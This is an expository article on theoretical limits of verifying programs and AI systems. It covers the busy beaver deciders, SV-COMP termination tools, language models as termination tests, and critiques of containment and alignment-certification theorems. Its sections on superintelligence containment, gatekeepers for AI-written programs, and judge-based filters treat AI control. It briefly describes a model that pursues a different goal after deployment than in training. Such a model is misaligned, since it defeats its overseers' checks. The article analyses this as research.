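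The new theorem covers tests that need to be correct only for graphs that satisfy a given condition. The problem remains hard if combining any two such graphs, with no edges between them, gives a graph that also satisfies the condition. Other conditions can make the problem easy. For example, if every graph has either all possible edges or none, a test can tell which by checking one pair of vertices.

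### The cost of verifying neural networks

A feed-forward neural network has a fixed number of inputs and no loops, so it resembles a circuit that uses arithmetic instead of logic. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Großmann stresses that this is a worst-case result, so it does not mean every network or property is hard to verify.

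A typical question is whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies others. Once we know which units have a positive sum, the network is a linear function, and we can answer the question in polynomial time by linear programming. A list of those units is therefore a certificate. But with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The problem is NP-hard because ReLU units can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) is 1 exactly when x or y is 1, and 1 − x is "not x". For x between 0 and 1, the value x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, so we can exclude all other inputs by adding this value as an output and requiring it to be 0. Finding an input that meets all the conditions is then the same as finding values that satisfy a logical formula.

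Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, accept inputs of different lengths. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a simplified kind called unique-hard-attention transformers. For each position in the input string, an attention layer selects the single position with the highest score and combines the numbers stored at the two positions. It breaks ties by taking either the leftmost or the rightmost position. A layer may select from all positions, only earlier ones or only later ones, and the model has no other information about position. The transformer accepts or rejects the string based on the numbers at the last position.

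Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. This means that both are among the hardest problems in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that programs can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A version of the timed argument for memory proves that some problems in EXPSPACE need more than polynomial memory, so these two do as well. Their intractability is therefore proved, while that of NP-complete problems depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

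The hardness proof uses tilings, as did the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The input string lists the tiles of a grid row by row, each with an N-bit column number. The transformer checks that the column numbers increase by one and that each tile matches both the previous tile in its row and the tile in the same column of the previous row. It finds the tile in the previous row by using attention to select the most recent position with the same column number. A transformer of size polynomial in N can thus check a grid with 2ᴺ columns, which is enough to describe the run of a Turing machine with 2ᴺ tape cells.

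Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers that encode a machine counting through all numbers of 2ⁿ bits. The transformers' size grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest string each one accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, this bound is a 309-digit number, so anyone who tests the transformer on inputs of realistic length will see it reject them all.

The problem is still decidable, because the numbers in the computation need only polynomially many bits, however long the input is. One can therefore translate the transformer into an exponentially long formula about positions in a string, and a known method checks whether any string satisfies it.

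The difficulty depends on details of the model. If every layer considers only earlier positions and resolves ties to the left, the problem is in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. If ties go to the right, it is EXPSPACE-hard again. Bergsträßer and colleagues also report a result by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention if the precision of the numbers is finite but has no fixed limit. Softmax attention takes a weighted average over many positions and is used in ordinary language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues' own hardness result holds for fixed precision, but only with unique hard attention.

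The EXPSPACE-hardness proof also needs inputs of unlimited length. If we ask only about strings of at most L symbols, and count L towards the size of the problem, the question is in NP, because an accepted string is a certificate that we can check by running the transformer. There may still be far too many strings to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

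## How well do partial tests work in practice?

No sound abstaining test covers every program, but a test may still cover every program in a finite collection, or most of the programs people care about. The most complete success of this kind is for Turing machines with five states and two symbols.

### The five-state busy beaver

In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. Running a machine for S(n) steps would show whether it ever halts, so no program computes S(n) for every n, but some individual values are known. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no five-state machine halts later than this requires showing that every machine still running at that point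 runs forever. The bbchallenge collaboration, an online group, did this in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof.

A five-state machine has a table of ten instructions, each with 21 options, which gives about 16.7 trillion tables. Many of these differ only in the names of the states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. The proof therefore starts from an empty table and fills in an instruction only when a run needs it, trying every option. If a machine runs forever without reaching a blank, so does every machine made by filling in its blanks, and one proof covers them all. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

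The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, which always finish and answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". In other words, they are sound abstaining tests. If one decider answers "unknown", the machine goes on to the next. In slightly simplified order, the steps settled these numbers of machines:

| Step | Never halts | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
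| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated Word List | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite Automata Reduction | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | 17 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

Loop detection alone settled almost 97% of the machines. It records the state and the symbol read at each step, and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If the head is in the same cell at the start of both occurrences, the machine will repeat these steps forever. It will also do so if the head starts each occurrence further to the right than ever before, or each further to the left, because it then repeats its moves on fresh tape.

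The next four deciders prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations (the tape's contents, the head's position and the state). The set must contain the starting configuration but no halting configuration, and every step from a member must lead to another member. It may include configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much simpler to describe than the machine's actual run. Three of the deciders use only sets that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a device that reads the tape with a fixed amount of memory. The other, the weighted version, also keeps a running total, so it can express conditions that a finite automaton cannot, such as "a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones".

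For 40 of the machines, the proof contains a ready-made automaton instead of searching for one. Contributors had found some of these automata by weeks of brute-force search and built others by hand. The proof only has to check that each one works, so it does not matter how they were produced.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, and contributors proved one by one that these never halt. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines. Georgi Georgiev, nicknamed Skelet, had picked out all thirteen in 2003, either because his own program could not settle them or because he thought they would be easy to prove by hand.

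A contributor known as mxdys assembled the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq. Coq checks that the deciders are correct and then runs them on all the machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121-line file that contains the theorem and the definitions it uses.

None of the deciders is general, so contributors studied the machines left undecided and designed new deciders for them. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes several more that the final proof did not need, each specialised in one kind of endless run.

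### Six states

The five-state deciders also work on many larger machines. There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. According to the bbchallenge wiki, contributors ran the deciders in May 2024 on 181,851 of them that earlier programs had left undecided, and only 35,788 remained. The wiki's *BB(6)* (2026) listed 1,314 unsolved machines in January 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The list was down to 608 by 30 October 2026, according to the wiki, which also reports that AI has helped far more with six-state machines than it did with five-state ones.

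Some of the machines that remain encode problems in number theory. The best known is Antihydra, which halts exactly if this program does:

```
x = 8, evens = 0, odds = 0
while odds <= 2 * evens:
    if x is even: x = 3x / 2,        evens = evens + 1
    otherwise:    x = (3x - 1) / 2,  odds = odds + 1
```

The values of x begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, as they would by chance, the odd ones will never outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that treats the sequence as random and puts the chance of Antihydra ever halting at about 4.84 × 10^(−224,394,395). The estimate is not a proof, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously hard question about a similar rule. Antihydra turned up in a list of all small machines and was not designed to be difficult.

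Halting machines can be hard to settle too. The longest known finite run of a six-state machine takes more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could simulate that run step by step, so someone has to understand the machine well enough to skip ahead. Contributors have simulated the unsolved machines for at least 10¹³ steps, which rules out only comparatively short runs.

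Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They describe this as part of a long tradition, in which Allen Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

### Termination of C programs

Software developers are more interested in programs that people write. The yearly competition SV-COMP runs verification tools on C programs whose correct answers the organisers already have. In one category, the tool must determine whether a program finishes on every input. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give results for 2,146 such tasks. In 1,346 of them the program always terminates, and in 800 it can run forever. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The three best tools did as follows:

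| Tool | Solved | Right answer, evidence unconfirmed | Wrong answer | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

The tools give almost no wrong answers, partly because the scoring makes it better for an unsure tool to give no answer. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a correct "can run forever" earns 1, but a wrong "terminates" loses 32 and a wrong "can run forever" loses 16.

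In the competition, a tool that answers that a program can run forever must supply a description of an endless run, called a witness, and a second tool must confirm it. A "terminates" answer does not yet need a witness, and counts as correct if it matches the expected answer. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports that PROTON has a sound method for finding endless runs, but otherwise falls back on "high-confidence" checks for termination. Its lack of wrong proofs is therefore a good record on these tasks, but may not carry over to others.

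The ranking also depends on which programs are tested. SV-COMP (2026) lists termination results separately for 215 tasks from Linux device drivers, where UAutomizer scored 201 of a possible 257 points and PROTON scored 37. On 32 tasks that use uthash, a C library for hash tables, PROTON scored 54 of 64 points and UAutomizer scored none.

### Language models as termination tests

Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025 to compare the models with the tools that entered that year. The prompt explained the penalties and told the models they could decline to answer. For a program that can run forever, the model also had to write a witness. Suppose a program reads a number x and adds 2 to it while x is even. The witness would trace the path into the loop, mark the condition that x is even, and lead back to the start of the loop.

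Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers scored single answers and also a stricter method, which draws ten of the 20 answers, ignores any that give no verdict, and abstains unless the rest agree. The highest possible score was 4,079.

| Model | Score, single answer | Score, ten answers | Abstained, single answer | Abstained, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
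| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

On the same tasks, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third with ten answers. Both models date from 2025, so their scores probably understate what language models could do by the end of 2026.

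Small differences in these scores mean little. SV-COMP gives each of four groups of tasks the same weight, and one group has only 34 tasks, so a single wrong answer of "terminates" in that group lowers the score by about 550 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON. The amount of computing also differed greatly, since the models ran on graphics processors or through commercial services, and producing ten answers took ten times as much computing as producing one.

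Abstaining helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points by declining to answer 23% of the tasks instead of 2%. Disagreement between a model's own answers is evidently a useful sign that it may be wrong, but not a reliable one, because a model can make the same mistake ten times.

The models were much worse at giving evidence. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, the checking tool accepted its witness only 41% of the time. Most rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a possible endless run. The true figure may be higher, because Sultan and colleagues used only one checking tool, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several tools confirms it. Models did better when they could just state which inputs make the program run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition in 87% of attempts on 40 short programs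 and in 77% of attempts on 40 programs with products and squares.

A language model and a checking tool can together form a sound test for endless runs if the test accepts only answers whose witnesses pass the check. With GPT-5, such a test would have covered about 41% of the programs that can run forever. The busy beaver proof uses its ready-made automata in the same way, since the search for a witness can be unreliable as long as the check is reliable. This method can't confirm the answer "terminates", because the models supplied no evidence for it.

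GPT-5 erred more often on long programs. The programs it wrongly classified as terminating averaged 13,492 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), compared with 4,422 for those it correctly classified as terminating. Many of its errors were on programs that run several threads at once.

### Halting on most programs

SV-COMP's tasks are a selection, so its results don't measure what share of all possible programs a test covers. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov studied that share in their 2006 paper, *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. They proved that for a certain kind of Turing machine, a fast test decides halting for a share of the n-state programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

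These machines have a tape with a left edge, where the head starts. The test runs the program until it halts, the head falls off the edge, or the program repeats a state. If a state repeats, the test answers "don't know". For a program with n states, the test needs at most about n steps.

This nearly always works because a randomly chosen program initially behaves like a random walk. Until it repeats a state, every instruction it uses is new, so each move is equally likely to be left or right. Half of all programs move left at once and fall off the edge, and another eighth fall off after moving right, left and left. A random walk eventually falls off with probability 1. A program with many states takes a long time to repeat one, so if n is large enough, it will almost certainly fall off first. By this reasoning, the test should abstain on about 3% of programs with a million states.

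The theorem holds whether or not falling off the edge of the tape counts as halting. Either way, the test succeeds because nearly all random programs break down before doing anything interesting. The proof also depends on the tape having an edge. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) restates the theorem and adds that nobody knew whether it holds for a tape that is infinite in both directions, the kind busy beaver machines use.

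Other ways of writing programs can be designed to make the problem easy. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of numbers almost decidable if we can decide membership for every number in some computable set of density one, meaning a set whose share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches 100% as N grows. Valmari's variant of C++, in which almost all long programs halt at once, has an almost decidable halting problem.

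In the effectively optimal languages of Bienvenu and colleagues, by contrast, a halting test that is never wrong must leave some fixed share of programs unanswered. The share of programs that halt in these languages does not approach a limit as programs get longer, whereas in Hamkins and Miasnikov's model it approaches 0 or 1, depending on whether running off the end of the tape counts as halting.

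The difference comes from how fast the number of programs grows. Hard programs built from others by adding c bits make up about 1 in 2^c of the total. But if we measure size in states, adding even one state to an n-state machine multiplies the number of possible programs by more than 16n². The hard programs then become a vanishing share of the total, although their number stays the same.

### Programs chosen to be hard

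A high success rate on a collection of programs is evidence that a test will work on similar programs, if nobody has selected them to defeat it. The people behind these results fitted their tests to the programs. The bbchallenge contributors designed deciders for the machines that were still undecided, and SV-COMP teams can run their tools on the tasks, inspect the failures and fix them before the final evaluation. Someone who wants to defeat a test can design a program around its weaknesses. Sultan and colleagues note that SV-COMP's tasks are not designed to be adversarial, and they did not study programs rewritten to mislead the models.

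Even short programs can be hard to test. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine that halts exactly if the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, contradict each other. If ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. Any test that ZF can prove sound must therefore return "unknown" for this machine. Otherwise, the test's result and the proof of its soundness would together prove in ZF that the machine never halts.

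Choosing hard programs affects sound and unsound tests differently. The bbchallenge proof covers every five-state machine. On larger machines, its deciders can at worst answer "unknown", because a proof checked in Coq shows that their other answers are always right. GPT-5's score is an average over 2,328 tasks, so it doesn't limit how often GPT-5 is wrong about programs chosen because it gets them wrong.

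## What has been proved about checking AI behaviour?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no program can reliably prevent a superintelligence from harming people. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They model it as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. R is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm on input D and lets it act otherwise.

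The argument uses two functions. Harm(R, D) is true if running R on D would harm humans, and false if not. Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm(R, D) is true and lets it run if not. To show that no total program computes Harm, they introduce a program called HaltHarm:

```
HaltHarm, on input (T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

T runs in isolation, so it cannot do harm itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, and a total program for Harm would solve the halting problem. A total program for Control would solve it too, because we could compute Harm by checking whether Control blocks R. Alfonseca and colleagues also state that any solution would have to simulate R in isolation. The proof does not need this assumption, and it also covers tests that only read the code.

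To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, they assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can be any input to such a machine, and that R's language contains an explicit operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

These assumptions do not imply the conclusion. An interpreter that runs any program it receives but never passes on the harmful operation can simulate a universal machine, yet in this model it never does harm. The proof also requires that, for every T and I, we can compute an input on which R does harm if and only if T finishes on I. HaltHarm meets this condition by design. An AI system might also meet it, for example if it obeys an instruction to run a program and then take a certain action, but the ability to simulate any program does not guarantee it.

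*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) presents a similar argument, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The interpreter is a counterexample if this means we can predict nothing important about the system. No total program can decide, for every input, whether the interpreter finishes, but we can easily prove that the interpreter never performs the harmful operation.

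Alfonseca and colleagues add that we might not recognise a superintelligence when it arrives, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide whether a machine is intelligent. They state the theorem for every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but it covers only properties of the function the machine computes. If intelligence depends partly on how quickly a machine finds its answers, Rice's theorem does not apply.

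### Doing harm or finishing harmlessly

If T runs forever, so does HaltHarm, and it never does any harm. We might therefore settle for a test that can give either answer about programs that run forever harmlessly. A stronger version of the theorem rules out this test too. Let A be the set of pairs (R, D) for which R does harm on D, and B the set of pairs for which R finishes on D without doing harm. These sets are recursively inseparable, by the earlier argument about programs that perform an action and programs that finish without performing it. Here the argument uses a variant of HaltHarm:

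```
BranchHarm, on input (T, I):
    r = result of running program T on input I
    if r is 0: harm humans
    otherwise: finish
```

If a total test separated A from B, running it on inputs of the form (T, T) would also separate the programs that return 0 on their own number from those that return 1.

As before, a partial decider exists. We can run R on D in an isolated simulation and watch what it does. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, considers a containment algorithm unusable if it may never answer. In the Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, he says that nobody would know whether the algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI.

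That objection is fair if we need a verdict on every program. But if we keep R contained until the simulation finishes, a missing verdict only means that we lose the benefits of some harmless programs, and no harmful program gets out. A more serious problem is that the simulation needs all of D in advance, and D is supposed to be the state of the world.

Pérez-Acle, who credits the HaltHarm construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, comes closest to stating the limit in terms of separators. In Pérez-Acle's setup, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which of them may run. Some programs are forbidden and the rest are permitted. Some permitted programs are also obligatory, meaning that the gatekeeper must admit them. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set of programs it admits contains every obligatory program and no forbidden one. A gatekeeper that always answers can succeed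 exactly when some computable set meets both conditions. One that may keep programs waiting forever can succeed exactly when some computably enumerable (c.e.) set meets them.

Suppose that the forbidden programs are those that do harm. What the gatekeeper can achieve depends on which programs are obligatory:

| Obligatory programs | Gatekeeper that always answers | Gatekeeper that may keep programs waiting |
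|---|---|---|
| all harmless programs | impossible | impossible |
| programs that finish without doing harm | impossible | possible, by isolated simulation |
| harmless programs of one easily recognised form | possible | possible |

The first row matters for programs meant to run indefinitely, such as servers, because an isolated simulation never clears them. For the last row, Pérez-Acle gives the example of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, also accepts only a limited class of programs, those it can prove safe, and rejects some safe ones.

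A test that has to classify every program as harmful or harmless will make mistakes, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case we must live with a small but positive error rate. But a test that is allowed to reject harmless programs can avoid ever accepting a harmful one.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can confirm a requirement on visible behaviour exactly when we can list finite records of behaviour such that a program complies if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. A gatekeeper can confirm "calls the audit procedure on input 0", because nothing the program does later can undo the call. It cannot confirm "never deletes a file", because the next step may always delete one, or "answers every request", because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. The theorem resembles the Rice–Shapiro theorem, but it also covers actions that are not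 part of a program's output.

### The reply from Cambridge

In February 2021, the month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that research on AI safety is hopeless. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, we can easily predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and researchers have verified that an operating system is correctly implemented.

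This is right, but a single program can be as hard to test as all programs together. No total test can separate the inputs on which the program BranchHarm does harm from those on which it finishes harmlessly. CSER therefore needs a second point, that we could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, so even an AI that surpassed humans at every task might not need to run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing to point out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason.

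CSER could have gone further, since the interpreter shows that an AI may even run arbitrary subroutines and still be provably harmless, so long as no harmful action depends on their results. That separation is harder to maintain for an assistant that writes programs to act on the world, as in Pérez-Acle's example, because these programs are meant to have effects. A gatekeeper can still refuse every program it cannot verify.

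The two papers also differ on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They conclude that it cannot help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a language that can express every computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The language is not an obstacle, because the verified operating system is also written in such a language. The input is a more serious difficulty, because a proof about a program's effects needs a description of the world in which the program acts.

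Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with the five-state busy beaver, for which about 40 machines were unsettled when they wrote. The bbchallenge collaboration has since settled all of them, some with proofs written for a single machine. This supports the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. The six-state machine Antihydra, which nobody designed to be difficult, is a reason for caution about CSER's claim that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

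In its reply, CSER describes the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk, and it does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice.

### Building aligned systems from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between arbitrary systems and systems designed for verification. They divide alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend, into two parts. Outer alignment means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment means ensuring that the system implements it.

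The theorem assumes that we already have a judge J, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Every input has at least one acceptable output, and at least one input also has an unacceptable one. A model is aligned if J accepts its output on every input. The theorem states that no total program decides whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

Melo and colleagues' informal proof uses the usual construction, in which a model runs the proposed test on its own code and then behaves so that the test's answer is wrong. Their formal proof is a version of Rice's theorem based on the halting problem. It treats a model that never produces any output as misaligned, even though there is no output for J to reject. The proof is easy to fix by swapping the roles of acceptable and unacceptable outputs.

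The informal proof is the stronger of the two. If the test always finishes, the model it misclassifies always answers. The aligned models that always answer are therefore recursively inseparable from the misaligned models that always answer. Any test that always finishes must misclassify at least one of these models, even if any result is accepted for models that sometimes run forever.

The theorem concerns outputs, but researchers often use "inner alignment" when asking about a model's learned goals. Melo and colleagues introduce the term with the example of a model that pursues the intended objective during training and a different one after deployment. J could detect this only through the outputs, so it would return the same result for two models with different goals but the same outputs.

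Melo and colleagues conclude from the theorem that we should build aligned systems from the start instead of testing arbitrary ones. The method is to start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that have the property and don't need to be tested afterwards. Their main example is the property of always finishing. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, as does any finite stack of layers, so both always finish. Operations that preserve other properties can be harder to find. For instance, two components may each return only numbers below 10, but adding their outputs can give a number above 10.

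Another of their proposals works for any model M that always finishes:

```
filtered model, on input i:
    o = output of M on i
    if J accepts o for input i: return o
    otherwise: return some output that J accepts for i
```

Every output of the filtered model is acceptable, and we do not need to verify M. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the main difficulty is then defining J. The filter may also make the model less accurate, because it replaces rejected outputs with a stock answer.

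The filter judges one output at a time. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) discuss agents that call a language model repeatedly. Each call may finish even if the agent never does, and a judge that approves each output separately may miss their combined effect. They suggest using a counter to force the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

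The earlier version also contains the claim that if we can ensure that a system halts, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, because we can then check all 2ᴸ of them, but it is false if inputs can be of any length. Suppose J accepts only the output 0. A model is then aligned if and only if it returns 0 on every input, and no test decides this even for Loop programs, all of which halt. Pérez-Acle makes the same objection to the idea that halting is enough.

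Melo and colleagues also argue that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to verify it, and so on. But if the computer receives no input while it runs, running two copies at different speeds needs only slightly more than twice the computer's memory, though it may take exponentially long.

### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system can have at most two of the three properties in their title. They define the properties as follows:

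- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has a non-zero chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses the program G described earlier, which checks records of the system's runs. People who trust the system can prove that G always halts, but a safe system can never output that conclusion, so it is not an AGI.

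The theorem follows from these definitions, but "safe" has an unusual meaning here. A system that gave accurate instructions for making a poison would count as safe. The same authors have also used the title *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which describes the result better.

The human proof assumes that the system is never wrong. A second AI with the same assumption could give the same proof, so the theorem does not give humans a special advantage over machines. The first system cannot use this assumption in the same way. If it assumed that it was never wrong, inferred that G always halts and gave that answer, G would run forever on the record of the answer, and the answer would be false. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove.

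Another version of the theorem applies to questions with a time limit. For a system A and a limit of T steps, consider this program:

```
program q:
    ask A whether q will still be running after T steps
    if A answers "yes": stop
    otherwise: loop forever
```

If A answered "yes" in much less than T steps, q would stop before the limit and A would be wrong. A safe system must therefore run for almost T steps or abstain. But people who trust A can prove in a few lines that q will still be running after T steps, because q stops only if A answers "yes". The same argument gives a graph with about T points, described by a short program, on which A needs almost T steps to determine that no path leads from one given point to another. All these questions are decidable, so this version does not depend on unlimited time or memory.

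Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that use randomness and may be wrong. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Every calibrated system that always finishes will always abstain on at least one program that halts with probability at least 0.99. They construct this program so that it runs the system many times on the program's own code and estimates how likely each answer is.

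### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no test of alignment can be simultaneously sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system). The argument consists of two theorems.

- A sound and complete test cannot be tractable. For simple neural networks, Agarwal cites the result of Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete, and assumes that P ≠ NP. For architectures that can simulate any program, Rice's theorem gives the result.
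- A sound and tractable test cannot be complete. It has time to try only finitely many inputs, and on all of these a misaligned system may behave exactly like an aligned one.

Both theorems state that no test has all three properties, so either would be enough on its own. They differ only in their assumptions.

The first theorem adds nothing to the cited results, and Agarwal presents its components as well established. The theorem is also too general as stated, because not every non-trivial property of a network is hard to verify. For example, we can check whether the output on one particular input is positive by evaluating the network once. Agarwal points out that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision cannot simulate every program, so the relevant limit for them is NP-hardness rather than undecidability.

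Agarwal's second theorem depends on the unstated assumption that the test can only run the system. But the paper defines the test as receiving the system itself, so the test could read the system's parameters. The main example system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a parameter θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal argues that no test can distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without trying an input between these values. But a test that reads θ can compare it with 0.05. Even a test that cannot read θ can try x = 0.05, which gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ = 0.05.

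If the second theorem held for tests that read the parameters, it would prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time test could decide whether a ReLU network satisfies linear conditions on a whole region of inputs, since this problem is no harder than an NP-complete one. The test would be sound, complete and tractable, even though the region contains infinitely many points. Agarwal claims that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP, but this is true only for tests without access to the system's internals.

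Agarwal's experiment uses a test that does inspect the network's internals. The network has two inputs and 32 hidden units, and its output should be at least 0.5 everywhere on a certain square. The test passes ranges of values through the layers to find a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified smaller squares that covered up to 49% of the full one. It failed on larger ones because its bounds become less precise as the region grows, though Agarwal takes the failure as confirmation of the second theorem. An exact test would be easy here, because 32 hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each. The network also got only 95% of a grid of test points right, so it may violate the condition somewhere on the square.

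The second theorem is essentially correct for tests that can only run the system, and proving it in this case requires neither Rice's theorem nor complexity theory. Evaluating a language model only by giving it prompts is a test of this kind.

### All machine sizes and all later versions

Whether a program does harm on a machine with bounded memory is decidable, but whether it does harm on a machine of some finite size is not. A program that does harm has used only a finite amount of memory when it does so, so it would also do harm on some finite machine. A test that covered all sizes would therefore solve the original problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem involves a similar contrast between one finite model and all finite models. This result does not undermine the proposal of Melo and colleagues, because a real system runs on one particular machine, and a proof about one particular program may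 well cover machines of every size.

Pérez-Acle notes that limits of this kind also apply to systems that improve themselves. We can derive one from BranchHarm. Suppose each program in a collection only stores a pair (T, I), and an update turns it into a program that runs BranchHarm on that pair. All the current versions are harmless, but no total test can separate the programs that will do harm after the update from those that will finish harmlessly.

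A guarantee is also possible for a system that is still changing. Suppose each update keeps the filter of Melo and colleagues and changes only the model M behind it. As long as M always finishes, every later version gives only acceptable outputs, even though it may compute a different function from the version before.

### From limits on testing to limits on alignment

Großmann uses such results to argue against alignment as a goal. Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where it is well defined, and that aligned systems could still cause harm through their interactions with each other and with society. The theorems about testing support the second claim. Großmann accepts that they describe the worst case and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, but argues that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment.

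That conclusion is correct, but it does not show that alignment is unsolvable. A way to build capable systems that we have good reason to trust would be enough, even without a test that gives the right answer about every system anyone could build. CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs applies here too.

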